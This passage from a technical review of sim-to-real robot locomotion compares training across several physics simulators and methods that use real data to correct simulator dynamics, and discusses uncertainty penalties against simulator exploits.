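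Training in all three simulators gave the best result in MuJoCo, but it was only 6.4 percentage points better than training in IsaacGym alone. Adding a simulator didn't always help. IsaacSim and Genesis together reached 10.0% in MuJoCo, slightly less than Genesis alone. Lei and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary randomisation in one simulator, using a single motion. In MuJoCo, the policies trained with randomisation succeeded in 10% of attempts and the policy trained in all three simulators in 100%, but a policy trained in two simulators also succeeded in only 10%. They also ran policies on a real G1 after training that combined several simulators with randomised physical values, but they give no scores for the robot.

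Lei and colleagues also prove that a mixture of simulators can be closer to reality than any one of them. The proof assumes that reality lies nearer to some mixture than to any single simulator. This assumption is plausible if the simulators err in different directions, for example if one has too much grip and another too little. If they all err in the same direction, the assumption fails, and the simulators have the same weakness as an ensemble whose members share an error.

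Disagreement between engines could also serve as an uncertainty estimate, because separately written engines are less likely to share a contact bug than five networks fitted to the output of one engine. PolySim trains on the mixture of simulators but doesn't lower the reward where they disagree.

### Learned corrections to an engine

The most recent methods keep the engine and use real data to correct it. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes three ways to do this: adjusting fixed values such as joint friction, training a network to shift the policy's target joint positions, or training one to change the torques. A torque correction can capture more because it acts at every simulator step, not only when the policy outputs an action.

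*ASAP* (2025) includes a version that corrects the predicted motion. It replays a real robot's actions in the simulator, trains a network to predict the difference between the real and simulated results, and adds that difference to each simulated step. The policy then trains further in the corrected simulator. Similar corrections have worked well on hardware. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) cites a drone that raced at the level of expert humans after its developers calibrated their simulator with Gaussian processes and nearest-neighbour regression.

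The place of the correction determines which exploits it can remove. *Contact-UAN* (2026) changes only the command that reaches the simulated joints:

corrected next state = engine(state, command + correction)

This keeps the engine's contact solver, so the network can't add forces that the solver wouldn't produce. But it also keeps any error in the solver, and a policy could still gain energy from a sinking foot. A correction added to the next state could cancel that energy if the real data included what should happen there. But it could introduce new errors in states without real data, just as a learned dynamics model can. *Contact-UAN* includes a hand-set penalty in training on how quickly the correction changes. The penalty makes the correction smoother but doesn't depend on how much data supports the correction.

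*ConCent* (2026) instead uses real data to restrict the policy. It adjusts the shapes of the simulated objects until the simulator reproduces one real demonstration, then lists the contacts in the order they occur. The policy learns to reproduce that sequence, which keeps it from exploiting contacts that never happen in reality but also discourages it from finding a better sequence than the demonstrated one.

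An uncertainty penalty would suit a corrected engine. Developers could train several corrections on the same real data and lower the reward where the corrections disagree. Where they had no data, they could also shrink the correction to zero and use the engine alone, which is usually a better guess than a network's extrapolation. The penalty would still matter there because the engine's own errors would return.

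There seems to be no published test of this combination on a robot. The closest example is the work on motorway traffic by Liu and colleagues, who use equations for vehicle flow to help reconstruct the state of the road from what a few cars can observe. Their reward includes a hand-set term for hard acceleration and braking as well as the penalty for disagreement. The equations guide the learned model, but the ensemble still learns the whole prediction rather than a correction to a physics engine, and they tested it only in simulation.
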